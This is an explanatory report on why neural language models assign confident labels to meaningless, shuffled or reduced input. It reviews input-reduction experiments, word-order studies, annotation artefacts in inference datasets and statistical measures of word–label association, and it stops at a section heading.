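# Why Neural Language Models Draw Decisions from Meaningless Input

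## What does it mean for a model to interpret meaningless input?

A neural language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to label or continue new text. These models often give confident answers to input that means nothing to a person, such as a question with all but one of its words deleted, a sentence in scrambled order, or a string of unrelated words. This matters because people use a model's confidence to decide when to trust it, and researchers use that confidence to work out which words an answer depended on.

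*Pathologies of Neural Models Make Interpretations Difficult* (Feng, Wallace and colleagues, 2018) describes a reading-comprehension model, which takes a passage and a question and marks the part of the passage that answers the question. In one passage, John Jacob Astor IV invests $100,000 in Nikola Tesla's new lighting system, but Tesla spends the money on his Colorado Springs experiments. The model was asked "What did Tesla spend Astor's money on?" and answered "Colorado Springs experiments" with a probability of 0.78. Feng and colleagues then deleted words from the question until only "did" remained. The model still gave the same answer, and its probability rose to 0.91.

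"Did" is an ordinary English word, but in this task a competent reader could not use it to justify any of the available answers. This report calls such input meaningless. A model "interprets" meaningless input when it returns a definite answer and assigns that answer a high probability. The term does not imply understanding. The probability is the model's confidence, which may not match how often the model is right. A model is calibrated when the two match.

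### From text to a label

The program first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and replaces each token with a list of numbers. Layers of arithmetic then mix these lists, so that the numbers for one word come to depend on its neighbours. A last layer turns the result into one score for each available answer. The scores can be any numbers, positive or negative. A function called softmax, which Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, treat under logistic regression, converts them into probabilities. It raises the constant e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total:

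$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_k}}$$

Natural language inference is the task of deciding whether one sentence (the premise) entails, contradicts or leaves open another (the hypothesis). One pair in SNLI, a large collection of examples for this task, has the premise "Well dressed man and woman dancing in the street" and the hypothesis "Two man is dancing on the street". Suppose a model's scores for this pair are 4 for contradiction and 0 for both entailment and neutral. Since e⁴ is about 54.6 and e⁰ is 1, contradiction gets a probability of 54.6 / 56.6, or about 0.96, and the other two labels get about 0.02 each.

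When the hypothesis is cut to the single word "dancing", the model still has the same three outputs, none of which means "this is not a sentence". Their probabilities still add up to 1, and the program still prints the label with the largest. The model that Feng and colleagues used still predicted "contradiction" for this pair, though the probability fell from 0.98 to 0.71. Softmax also depends only on the differences between the scores, not their overall level. Scores of −6, −10 and −10 give the top label the same probability, 0.96, as scores of 4, 0 and 0. A text that fits every label badly can therefore get a probability near 1 for one label if it fits that label less badly than the others.

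This explains why the model always gives an answer, but not why it is confident. The model could produce three equal scores for any text, which would give each option a probability of 0.33. The puzzle is why it so often doesn't do this when the text is nonsense.

The Tesla model works similarly, but it assigns probabilities to the words of the passage instead of the three labels. One classifier estimates how likely each word is to begin the answer, another estimates how likely each word is to end it, and the program picks the span with the highest product of the two probabilities. Every possible output is a piece of the passage, so given "did", the model could only have returned some phrase about Astor, Tesla and the money.

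Chat models work differently, which matters for the findings after about 2022. A chat model also ends in a softmax, but its labels are all the tokens in its vocabulary. It computes a probability for every possible next token, picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. This design doesn't force the model to give a substantive answer. It can write "I don't understand the question", and whether it does depends on what training has made probable. Its confidence is also harder to measure, because it may divide its probability among many wordings of the same answer.

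### Origins in image recognition

The idea came to text from image recognition. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, described a "rubbish class" of degenerate inputs that a person would put in none of a classifier's categories. They fed 10,000 images of random noise to a network trained to read handwritten digits, and counted an error whenever it gave any digit a probability above 0.5. It erred on 98% of them, with an average confidence of 92.8%. With the softmax replaced by ten independent yes-or-no outputs, which allow the network to reject every digit, the error rate was still 68%, so the forced choice explains only part of the problem. At about the same time, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, produced "fooling images" by making random changes to pictures and keeping whichever variant scored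 highest. The results look like static or abstract patterns, yet digit-reading networks labelled them with 99.99% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues attributed such errors to the nearly linear behaviour of neural networks, which makes scores grow as an input moves away from the training data (doubling the scores above to 8, 0 and 0 raises 0.96 to 0.999). Their explanation was originally for adversarial examples, which are small deliberate changes to an image that flip its label, and it has not held up well there. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it directly and found the networks unusually non-linear in the directions of those changes. Feng and colleagues applied the idea of rubbish examples to text, but they point out that "did" is only a few deletions away from a sensible question, whereas noise is far from anything in the training data.

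### Kinds of meaningless input

Experimenters have produced nonsense in six main ways, each of which leaves different information that a model could still use. Reduced text keeps only a word or two, such as "did". Shuffled text keeps every word but loses the order, as in "money Tesla on did Astor's what spend". A patient reader can often put a short shuffled sentence back together, so shuffled text does not always meet the definition.

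Text filled with random words can keep the grammar of a question and little else. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) replaced every word of "Where is Paris located?" except "Paris" with an unrelated word of the same part of speech. The result was "Quickly sit Paris clouded?", and a model still answered "France". This example is not typical. When they trained three sizes of the OLMo-2 model on sentence patterns of this sort, accuracy was above 0.9 on the original wording and between 0.13 and 0.24 on the random-word versions.

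Other nonsense comes from automatic search, in which a program tries many strings and keeps those that push a model towards a chosen output. Some searches produce gibberish. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) looked instead for readable instructions unrelated to the task, and filtered out any that contained words from its subject or hints on how to solve it. They started with 24 candidates and ran three rounds, using the best five to generate new ones. With such an instruction before each question, a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model averaged 73% over seven benchmarks, against 60% with the standard request to reason step by step. A 0.8-billion-parameter Qwen model gained nothing (43% against 44%). The researchers left the questions intact, so only part of the input was irrelevant.

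Some inputs are missing a part. The experimenter removes the premise and leaves the hypothesis, or removes a multiple-choice question and leaves the options. The remaining sentences are fluent and make sense, but a reader has no grounds for choosing an answer.

The last kind of meaningless input is the well-formed question that makes no sense. BullshitBench is a set of 100 such questions on software, finance, law, medicine and physics. One of them, quoted in AI Productivity's *Claude Dominates "Bullshit Benchmark"*, asks how much of the swings in a company's quarterly earnings is explained by the font weight of its invoices, as opposed to the colours of its financial dashboards. In results from spring 2026, Arena, which compares chat models, found that models clearly rejected between 2% and 91% of the questions, depending on the model and its settings.

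A text can look odd and still have a meaning. Olsen and Padó (2026), in *Finding Sense in Nonsense with Generated Contexts*, asked crowd workers to rate 200 sentences from five collections of implausible or impossible sentences. The workers judged 45.5% purely nonsensical, but only 24.5% once a language model had supplied a short context. The rating of "The thunderstorm runs the portrait" rose from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale when the context described flashes of lightning that made the things in the painting appear to run. The ratings were noisy, so the exact percentages deserve little weight, but the size of the drop is a good reason to have people attempt the same task as the model before anyone calls its input nonsense. Feng and colleagues did this, and their readers did far worse with the shortened questions than with the originals.

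### Candidate causes

Several of the proposed causes depend on how developers test a model. They split their labelled examples into training data, which the model learns from, and test data, which they hold back. They usually split the examples at random, so both sets share the same quirks. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) shows why this is a problem, using a small network that learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did well on new pictures with the same layout but did no better than chance when the layout changed. It had learned to use location instead of shape, which a person would have used, and testing it on similar pictures would not have revealed this.

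Seven explanations for confident answers to nonsense recur in the literature. Each comes with a prediction that helps to tell it from the others.

1. Dataset artefacts are patterns that the making of a dataset leaves behind, such as a word that annotators happened to use mostly when writing contradictions. They are in the data, so finding them takes no neural network: simple word counts should already predict the label.

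2. Shortcut learning is something the model does. It has picked up a rule that works on the usual test data and fails when the data change, as location did for the stars and moons. Such a model should do well on ordinary tests and badly once someone breaks the link between cue and label, and its answer to a meaningless text should follow whatever cue is left in it.

3. Overfitting means fitting the particular training examples, or the training loss (the quantity that training minimises), at the expense of new data. By the scheme of Geirhos and colleagues, a rule that overfits the examples already fails on ordinary test data, where a shortcut passes. If overfitting of either sort were to blame, copies of the model saved early in training should be less prone to confident answers on nonsense.

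4. The model may have had no training to doubt, because no training example ever had "none of these" as its right answer. Adding such examples should then fix the problem at little cost. Results with images are split. Nguyen and colleagues retrained their networks with fooling images as an extra class and then bred new ones. For a network that classifies photographs, median confidence in the new images fell from 88% to 12%. For the digit reader, fifteen rounds of the same treatment did not help.

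5. The input may hold usable information that people overlook. Brandon Carter and colleagues, in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies* (2020), studied classifiers that find strong evidence for a class in parts of an image with nothing meaningful in them. According to MIT's *Nonsense can make sense to machine-learning models*, some stayed confident with 95% of the picture gone, and the leftover signals were valid in the dataset. Carter himself puts the blame on the datasets, which brings this case close to an artefact. To count as a separate cause, the information has to hold up in data that someone else collected in another way: a model that learns only from damaged texts should still label damaged texts from the new source better than chance.

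6. A model may infer the missing part. Four answer options can narrow down what the question must have been, and a short passage leaves only so much to ask about. A model that does this should, on request, write a question close to the original, and it should answer best where its reconstruction is closest.

7. Training may reward answering. Under right-or-wrong grading, a guess with a 10% chance of being correct earns 0.1 points on average, and "I don't know" earns nothing. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, argue that such grading keeps confident falsehoods alive in chat models. They have unknown facts in mind, such as a stranger's birthday, and applying the argument to senseless questions is a further step. Arena suggests something similar about training for step-by-step reasoning, which may teach a model to solve whatever it gets; in several model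 families, switching reasoning on lowered the share of nonsense questions rejected. On this account, a grading scheme that takes points off for wrong answers should produce more refusals even if the model learns nothing new about the world.

These causes can work together. An artefact affects a model's answers only if the model learns to use it as a shortcut, and a model that was never trained to be uncertain may then give the shortcut's answer with full confidence. The Tesla case alone doesn't show which cause was at work. The model may have learned to favour phrases of a certain type or position regardless of the question, or it may have relied on the fact that a two-sentence passage about a sum of money has one most likely question. In either case, it would have marked "Colorado Springs experiments".

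## How often do models keep their answer when the meaning is removed?

Text classifiers from 2018 to 2021 usually kept their answer. Depending on the task and the type of damage, they gave the same label to between half and nine-tenths of the texts that researchers had scrambled or stripped of content, and their confidence fell by only a few points. Most of these older models belonged to the BERT family and had at most a few hundred million parameters. They learned from large amounts of text by filling in hidden words, and were then trained further on a single task with fixed labels. The figures do not apply directly to chat models, which are far larger and can reply in free text.

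### Deleting the least important word

The one-word question "did" came from a procedure that Feng and colleagues call input reduction. It starts by scoring each word. Let x be the text, x₋ᵢ the same text without its i-th word, y the answer the model first gave, and f(y | x) the probability it assigned to that answer. The importance of the word is the drop in probability when it goes:

$$g(x_i \mid x) = f(y \mid x) - f(y \mid x_{-i})$$

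If deleting a word lowers the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, its importance is 0.30. If the probability rises, the importance is negative. Calculating importance exactly takes one run of the model per word, so Feng and colleagues estimated it from the gradient, which measures how fast the output changes as the numbers representing a word change. This method gives all the scores in one pass forward and back through the network, and it resulted in the same words being deleted as the exact calculation.

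The deletion loop then runs as follows:

1. Score every word in the current text.
2. Delete the word with the lowest score.
3. Run the model on what remains. If its answer is the same, go back to step 1.
4. If the answer has changed, stop and keep the last text that preserved it.

Always deleting the lowest-scoring word can leave a longer text than a different early deletion would have. Feng and colleagues therefore added a beam search, which follows several partly shortened versions at once. At each step, they tried deleting up to five of the least important words, and fewer as the text got shorter.

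One example uses a passage about two Super Bowl teams. The Panthers practised at San Jose State and the Broncos at Stanford University. The model gave the correct answer, "Stanford University", at every step below. The two probabilities are for the first and last words of the answer.

| Question given to the model | First word | Last word |
|---|---|---|
| Where did the Broncos practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.90 | 0.89 |
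| Where did the practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice for the Super Bowl? | 0.91 | 0.88 |
| Where did practice the Super Bowl? | 0.92 | 0.89 |
| Where did practice the Super? | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Where did practice Super? | 0.93 | 0.90 |
| did practice Super? | 0.40 | 0.50 |

"Broncos", the word a reader needs most, had the lowest score and was removed first. Without it, a reader can't tell which team the question is about, yet the model's confidence hardly changed until "Where" was removed. The model seems to have relied more on the kind of answer wanted than on the team's name. "Practice" may also have helped, since in the passage the Broncos "practiced at" Stanford, whereas the Panthers "used" a facility.

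Feng and colleagues ran the procedure on three tasks: SQuAD (questions about a passage), SNLI (natural language inference) and VQA (questions about a picture). They shortened only the question or hypothesis and left the passage, premise or picture unchanged. On average, 2.27 words remained on SQuAD, 1.50 on SNLI and 2.30 on VQA. Confidence fell slightly on SQuAD and SNLI and rose on VQA. These results show how little text can be enough to preserve a model's answer, but they don't measure how often the answer would survive random damage, because the procedure searches for texts that preserve it.

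To check that the shortened examples were nonsense, the researchers took 200 examples per task that the model had answered correctly. They gave the originals to one group of crowd workers and the shortened versions to another. On SQuAD, the workers' F1 score, which measures overlap with the correct answer, was 80.58 on the originals and 31.72 on the shortened versions. On VQA, their accuracy was 76.11% and 40.60%, respectively. The model got all of the shortened examples right because the shortening procedure had kept its answers fixed.

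On SNLI, the workers' accuracy fell from 76.40% to 27.66% on entailment, but only from 76.20% to 60.60% on contradiction and from 55.40% to 52.66% on neutral. The neutral result is easy to explain, since someone who sees a stray word will naturally say that the premise neither supports nor contradicts it. But guessing cannot explain all three figures. If the workers' choices had been unrelated to the correct label, their accuracies on the three labels would have added up to about 100%, whichever label they favoured, rather than the actual 141%. Some of the shortened hypotheses must therefore have kept useful information, as the single word "sleeping" would after a premise about a man running.

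In a second test, workers saw the original input and chose between two shortened versions of it, one from input reduction and one with words deleted at random. Their choices split almost evenly, so the words that were enough for the model looked no more sensible to people than a random selection.

Later methods replace words instead of deleting them, partly because input reduction can leave a readable clue, such as "fascinating" from a film review. *Annealing Genetic-based Preposition Substitution for Text Rubbish Example Generation* (2023) changed "The people are standing still on the curb" to "The within are without among on the until", and the model's confidence in "contradiction" rose from 95% to 100%. In *Multiobjective Simulated Annealing-Based Stopwords Substitution for Rubbish Text Attack*, Li, Yang and colleagues extended the approach to other common function words and reported the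 same insensitivity to meaning in large language models.

### Nine ways to damage a text

To measure how often models keep their answers, researchers must choose how to damage the input without regard to whether the answer changes. In *BERT & Family Eat Word Salad*, Gupta, Kvernadze and Srikumar (2021) applied nine fixed "destructive transformations" to whole test sets. They mainly tested RoBERTa, a member of the BERT family, using separate versions for inference, paraphrase detection and the sentiment of film reviews.

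Four of the transformations change word order. They sort the words alphabetically, reverse them, shuffle them so that no original neighbours stay together, or replace one text of a pair with a sorted copy of the other. Four more use importance scores like those of Feng and colleagues. Three of these delete the less important half of the words, replace them with random ones, or replace them with copies of an important word. The fourth replaces one text of a pair with the most important word of the other. The ninth transformation uses an old type of statistical translation program, trained only on examples with a single label. It produces broken sentences full of phrases typical of that label, such as "The relationship of this is not a thing in the beginning."

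Crowd workers judged 100 sentences from each transformation. They found 95% of the reordered sentences incomprehensible, 94% of those edited by importance and 80% of those from the translation program, compared with 8% of unchanged sentences.

The researchers then measured agreement, the share of examples whose predicted label stayed the same. On MNLI, an inference dataset that covers more kinds of writing than SNLI, agreement was 82% for reordering, 66% for edits by importance and 57% for the translation program's output. Random choice among three labels would give 33%. The first two averages are slightly inflated because, for the two transformations that copy material from one text to the other, Gupta and colleagues counted how often the model answered "entailment" instead of comparing its answer with the original one. Without those two transformations, the averages are 78% and 61%.

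Average confidence fell only slightly, from 98.3% on intact text to 94.6% on damaged text for MNLI, and from 99.8% to 99.1% for film reviews. In one case, the hypothesis "Making certain distinctions is imperative in looking back on the past" became "back certain distinctions imperative in is looking making on past the". RoBERTa still chose "entailment", with a probability of 0.97 instead of 0.99.

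Larger models did no better. Average agreement on MNLI was 72% for the smaller RoBERTa and 74% for the larger one. The problem also extended beyond the BERT family. Two older recurrent networks, which by design process words in order, scored 74% and 76%.

People did much worse than the models when asked to label the damaged texts by "reconstructing the inputs to the best of their abilities". They got 35% right on MNLI and 49% on film reviews, both close to chance, compared with 77% and 83% on intact text. The scores on damaged text pool all nine transformations, including those that remove half the words, so they don't show how well people can label a text that is only out of order.

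### One word order or most of them

In *UnNatural Language Inference*, Sinha, Parthasarathi and colleagues (2021) shuffled both sentences of each MNLI pair 100 times, never leaving a word in its original position, and ran the larger RoBERTa on every version. For 98.7% of the pairs, at least one of the 100 orders produced the correct label. With the words in their normal order, the model labeled 90.6% of the pairs correctly.

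A program that picked one of the three labels at random would do even better on this measure, so the result doesn't show that shuffling helped. The measure requires only one correct answer across 100 shuffled orders, and the program's chance of missing the correct label every time is (2/3)¹⁰⁰, or about 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁸. It would therefore score essentially 100%. Each additional order would make the measure even easier to satisfy.

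The same study's stricter measures are more informative. For 79.4% of the pairs, the model gave the correct label on more than a third of the shuffled versions; random labelling would do so for about half the pairs. Among pairs the model had first answered correctly, it kept the correct label on an average of 70.7% of the shuffled versions, against 33% for random labelling. Its accuracy across all the shuffled versions, including those of pairs it had first got wrong, works out at about 67%.

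Shuffling reduced the model's accuracy by roughly a quarter. A program that ignored word order would have lost nothing. InferSent, an older recurrent network, came closer to ignoring order, keeping the correct label on 84% of the shuffled orders for pairs it had originally labelled correctly. RoBERTa did better when shuffling placed words beside the parts of speech they usually appear next to, which suggests that it could partly recover the original structure. Even among the orders that preserved the fewest neighbouring pairs of words, 66% received the correct label.

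The effect also appeared in Chinese, where 73% of the shuffled orders kept a correct answer. It was much weaker on ANLI, a harder English collection, where the figure was between 39% and 48%. The model did badly on ANLI in any order, so some of its correct answers on the original text may have been lucky guesses, which shuffling would not preserve.

Sinha and colleagues also asked two experts in language inference to label 200 shuffled pairs. They scored 58% and 38%. The model had labelled all 200 correctly, but only because the researchers had selected word orders on which it succeeded. A fairer comparison uses the half of the sample that the model had also labelled correctly in normal order. The experts scored 65% and 41% on that half, and the model averaged 71% over all orders of pairs of this kind. The better expert came within 6 points of the model, although the selected orders may have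 been easier than most. Two people are too few to measure the gap between model and human, especially when their own scores differ by 24 points.

### What a shuffled sentence still contains

Shuffled text can still carry an informative signal, although Gupta and colleagues describe their transformations as erasing any such signal. In *Out of Order*, Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) shuffled "the film 's performances are thrilling" into "'s thrilling film are performances the". RoBERTa labelled the result positive with a probability that rounds to 1.00, and most readers would agree, since "thrilling" is still there. Pham and colleagues estimate that the single most influential word is enough to predict at least 60% of the labels in this collection of film reviews.

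One study tested three BERT-family models on six tasks with two possible answers, shuffling the words of one sentence in each example. It used only examples the models had answered correctly before the shuffling, with equal numbers for each label, so random guessing would get 50% right.

| Task | Correct answers kept | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence grammatical? (CoLA) | 51% | 0.93 | 0.95 |
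| Does one text entail the other? (RTE) | 76% | 0.81 | 0.80 |
| Are the two questions duplicates? (QQP) | 83% | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| Are the two sentences paraphrases? (MRPC) | 84% | 0.91 | 0.89 |
| Is the film review positive? (SST-2) | 84% | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Does the text answer the question? (QNLI) | 89% | 0.98 | 0.96 |

The 51% on the grammar task is a success. The models correctly called nearly all the shuffled sentences unacceptable, and half of the originals already had that label. Networks of the same design can therefore detect broken word order when their training requires it. Training on the other tasks required this much less, and Gupta and colleagues found that models trained only on shuffled sentences did almost as well on normal ones.

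Some unchanged answers can't be justified by the information that remains in the input. Pham and colleagues also swapped two nouns, which keeps the grammar intact but can change the meaning. For example, they changed "How long did Phillips manage the Apollo missions?" to "How long did Apollo manage the Phillips missions?" The accompanying text states how long Phillips managed Apollo, but RoBERTa still classified it as answering the new question, with a probability of 0.99.

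The researchers traced this partly to 15 of the network's 144 attention heads, components that link words to one another. These 15 matched similar words in the question and the text. Switching them off cut accuracy on previously correct examples from 100% to 76%, while switching off 15 random heads cut it only to 97%. The model was using real information about which words the two texts share, but that information is not enough to determine who managed what.

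The better objection to the models is that they are overconfident on shuffled text. On film reviews, 84% of correct labels survived shuffling, so a calibrated model should be about 84% confident on average, but these models averaged 96%. On duplicate questions, they averaged 96% confidence and kept 83% of their correct answers. The gap was much smaller on the entailment task, where they averaged 80% confidence and kept 76%. The real gaps are probably wider, since Pham and colleagues left out the examples that the models had got wrong before shuffling. High confidence can still be reasonable in individual cases, as it is with "thrilling", but the models were nearly as confident when the deciding word was missing.

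Gupta and colleagues overwrote the less important half of the words in each text with copies of an important word. Crowd workers found every sampled text incomprehensible. RoBERTa changed its label on half of the MNLI examples, but its average confidence was still 90%.

### Newer models

Experiments on shuffled text in 2025 and 2026 mostly measure accuracy or internal processing, so they don't directly update these agreement figures. The closest is Schmaltz (2025), *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations*, which tested Phi-3.5-mini (3.8 billion parameters) and Mixtral 8x7B (47 billion) on shuffled film reviews and factual statements. Schmaltz kept the original labels for the reviews, since the words alone might support them, and counted every shuffled statement as false. He then accepted only answers with an estimated probability of at least 0.95, a common way to filter out unreliable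 ones. Ordinary softmax probabilities and several standard corrections to them generally did badly on the shuffled texts. An estimate that also accounted for the input's distance from the training examples rejected these texts much more reliably.

Much larger models can also use scrambled text if the useful parts remain. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains*, had three reasoning models write out their working on a set of problems. They then shuffled all the words, returned the scrambled working to the same model with the original question, and made it answer immediately. On AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 90% with the scrambled working and 89% with the intact version. OLMo-3.1-32B scored 78% with both, while GPT-OSS-120B fell from 91% to 62%. With randomly drawn words in place of the working, no model scored above 4%.

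The written working often contained the final answer, so these models may have been finding a number in it more than following its argument. Hiding all the digits reduced accuracy to zero. But adding false answers three times as often as the true one made no difference, so the models were not simply choosing the most frequent candidate.

By contrast, scores fell sharply on programming problems, where word order is essential. OLMo's score dropped from 56% to less than 1%, DeepSeek's from 63% to 27% and GPT-OSS's from 50% to 31%. On multiple-choice science questions, scores fell by nine to sixteen percentage points. How well a model tolerates shuffling thus depends heavily on whether the individual words are enough for the task, much as it did for the older classifiers on film reviews and grammar.

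*How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026) tests understanding scrambled text separately from restoring its order, using short fixed expressions that have only one conventional order. People can often put the scrambled characters back in order, whereas language models frequently explain the meaning correctly but fail to restore the expression. A correct answer to scrambled text therefore doesn't show that the model first restored the original order.

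An unchanged answer doesn't show that a model processes scrambled and normal text alike. *Scale, Drivers, and Limits of Representational Alignment Across Large Language Models* (2026) compares the internal representations of pairs of models by checking whether the same sentences are similar to each other in both. The score was 0.47 when both models received normal sentences, 0.44 when one received paraphrases, and 0.22 when one received scrambled sentences. Scrambling made almost no difference in the first layer, but the gap grew through the middle of the network, so the later layers respond to word order or to the meaning that depends on it. These scores compare representations rather than answers, and a model can still produce the same label from different representations.

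How damaged a text looks to a person is also a poor guide to how much the damage affects a model. In *The Text Uncanny Valley*, Tong, Xu and colleagues (2026) inserted spaces inside words, as in "int er nation al", and asked models to find lines that someone had added to or removed from a document. GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Flash and Claude 4.5 Haiku did worst when the damage was moderate and partly recovered when a space separated every letter. The researchers suggest that the models can work with whole words or single letters but struggle with an irregular mixture. On school mathematics problems with the same damage, GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Haiku stayed close to their best scores. Keeping the answer was right there, because a reader can still understand the problems.

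## Can the answers in benchmark datasets be predicted from single words?

In natural language inference, single words often predict the answer, though sentence length, grammar and combinations of words also contribute. On SNLI, a program that reads only the hypothesis chooses the correct label about two times in three, even though the label is supposed to depend on the premise. Always choosing the most common label would be right about one time in three. These patterns in the hypothesis help to explain why models keep their answers when the text is damaged. For example, a shuffled or shortened hypothesis that still contains "sleeping" retains a good clue to the label its author had in mind.

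### How crowd workers left clues

The crowd workers who wrote SNLI's hypotheses saw a photo caption, which served as the premise, and wrote three hypotheses for it: one that was definitely true, one that might be true, and one that was definitely not true. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta et al., 2018) describes the habits they fell into. For the caption "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock", the entailed hypothesis gave the number of people ("at least three"), the neutral one added a purpose ("to help provide for her family"), and the contradiction added a "not".

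All three sentences are good answers to the request, but when thousands of workers use the same tricks, single words start to predict the label. For entailments, workers replaced specific words with general ones, such as "dog" with "animal" or "guitar" with "instrument". For neutral hypotheses, they added details that the caption left open, such as "tall" or "sad". For contradictions, they used "nobody" or "no", or wrote that someone was sleeping, which rules out almost any activity. Even "cat" became a sign of contradiction, probably because so many of the photos showed dogs.

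The instructions may have encouraged some of this. They included a sample caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as its entailment. "Animal" and "outdoors" were both among the five words most strongly linked to entailment.

The length of a hypothesis also helps predict its label. About half of the hypotheses with twelve or more words are neutral, and about half of those with five or fewer are entailments. Some workers seem to have written entailments by deleting words from the premise. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word also appears in the premise, compared with 0.2% of other hypotheses.

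### Labelling hypotheses without their premises

A partial-input baseline measures how well such clues predict the label. Researchers remove part of every example, train a new model on what is left, and test it on examples cut in the same way. They compare its accuracy with that of the majority-class baseline, which always gives the most common label. Gururangan and colleagues removed the premises and trained fastText, a simple classifier that uses single words and pairs of neighbouring words. It correctly labelled 67.0% of SNLI examples, against 34.3% for the majority-class baseline, and 53.9% of MNLI examples, against 35.4%.

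Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, ran the same test on ten datasets, using the recurrent network InferSent.

| Dataset | How the pairs arose | Most common label | Hypothesis only |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 34.3% | 69.0% |
| MNLI | Workers wrote hypotheses | 35.5% | 55.5% |
| SPR | Programs converted another dataset | 65.4% | 86.6% |
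| SciTail | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 60.0% | 66.6% |
| JOCI | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 57.3% | 62.6% |
| FN+ | Programs converted another dataset | 57.5% | 61.1% |
| ADD-1 | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 85.3% | 85.3% |
| SICK | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 56.9% | 56.9% |
| DPR | Programs converted another dataset | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| MPE | Workers labelled ready-made pairs | 42.4% | 42.4% |

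The largest gains relative to the majority baseline came on datasets where workers had written the hypotheses. But SPR also showed a large gain, although workers had not written its hypotheses, and the hypothesis-only model beat the best published result on that dataset (80.6%) for models that saw both sentences. Four datasets showed no gain, so strong clues of this kind are not inevitable.

In FN+, few frequent words pointed to one label. The clue was whether the hypothesis was grammatical, which counting single words would not have revealed. The dataset's creators had replaced a word in each premise with a possible paraphrase, and bad replacements produced broken sentences such as "That is the way the system creations". Poliak and colleagues checked 200 hypotheses by hand. Of those the model had correctly labelled as entailed, 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it had correctly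 labelled as not entailed.

Similar tests have revealed the same problem in other tasks. The survey *Data and its (dis)contents* (Paullada, Raji and colleagues, 2020) lists argument reasoning and reading comprehension among the tasks where models trained on incomplete input did well, although a person given the same input could do little more than guess. The hypothesis-only model is still a standard tool. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026), for example, builds one on ELECTRA, a relative of BERT.

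### How to measure the link between a word and a label

The simplest measure is the share of a word's appearances that come with a given label. In SNLI, Poliak and colleagues counted 52 appearances of "Nobody", all in contradictions. "Sleeping" appeared 108 times, 88% in contradictions, and "tall" appeared 44 times, 93% in neutral hypotheses. The shares were much more even in MPE, where the hypothesis-only model gained nothing. Its most frequent contradiction word, "sitting", appeared in contradictions only 51% of the time.

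Gururangan and colleagues used pointwise mutual information (PMI), which compares how often a word and a label occur together with how often they would do so by chance:

$$\text{PMI}(w, l) = \log \frac{p(w, l)}{p(w)\,p(l)}$$

A PMI of zero means that the label is as common among examples containing the word as it is overall. If the labels are equally common, ranking words by PMI gives the same order as ranking them by the share above. Both methods rank rare words too high, because a word that appears once always has a share of 100%. Gururangan and colleagues reduced this problem by adding 100 to every count, which moves the PMI of rare words towards zero.

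Even so, the words with the highest PMI are uncommon. The top five for contradiction in SNLI each appear in 0.1% to 3.2% of contradictions. They can't produce 67% accuracy by themselves, so many weaker clues must contribute.

*Competency Problems* (Gardner, Merrill and colleagues, 2021) proposes a statistical test that finds the weaker clues. It assumes that a good test of language understanding is a "competency problem", in which no single feature, such as the presence of one word, carries any information about the label. With three labels, every word should appear with each label a third of the time, and only combinations of words should carry information about the label. Any departure from this that is too large to be chance counts as an artefact.

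The test uses a z-statistic, which measures how far an observed share lies from the expected one, in units of the variation that chance would produce:

$$z = \frac{\hat{p} - p_0}{\sqrt{p_0(1 - p_0)/n}}$$

Here n is the number of times the word appears, p̂ is the share of those appearances with a given label, and p₀ is the share expected if the word is unrelated to the label. Suppose a dataset has three balanced labels, and a word appears 900 times, with the label "neutral" in 45% of those cases. Then p₀ is 1/3, and the bottom of the fraction is √((1/3 × 2/3) / 900), or about 0.0157. The top is 0.45 − 0.333, or 0.117, so z is about 7.4.

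Testing thousands of words will produce some large values by chance. Gardner and colleagues therefore set a strict threshold, dividing a 1% error rate by SNLI's 28,000 distinct words. The resulting threshold is a z of about 5, so the word in the example would count as an artefact. A word that appears nine times, six of them with "neutral", has a larger share (67%) and a higher unsmoothed PMI than the example word, but its z is only about 2.1. The test picks out common words that are slightly associated with a label, which PMI ranks low. In SNLI, "for" and "to" had the highest z for the neutral label, and "there" had the highest for entailment.

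A high z shows that a link is real, but not that it is strong. If a word appears 90,000 times and 35% of those appearances are in neutral examples, z is above 10, although knowing the word improves the accuracy of a guess by less than two percentage points. The number of artefacts found also grows with the size of the dataset. Gardner and colleagues found far fewer in a random 24% of SNLI than in the whole dataset, even though the same workers had written both. Judging how much a model could gain from these links therefore requires knowing how strong they are.

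Collecting more examples in the same way does not remove the links. Gardner and colleagues show this with a simple model of how people create data. Suppose a word is equally common in positive and negative examples, but people discard a negative example containing it with probability r and draw another. For every positive example with the word, 1 − r negative ones survive, so the positive share becomes

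$$\frac{1}{1 + (1 - r)} = \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

If people discard half of these negative examples, the share rises from 1/2 to 2/3 and stays near 2/3 however many examples they collect. The model explains why size alone doesn't fix a dataset, though it isn't meant to describe how annotators think.

### Words that are legitimately informative

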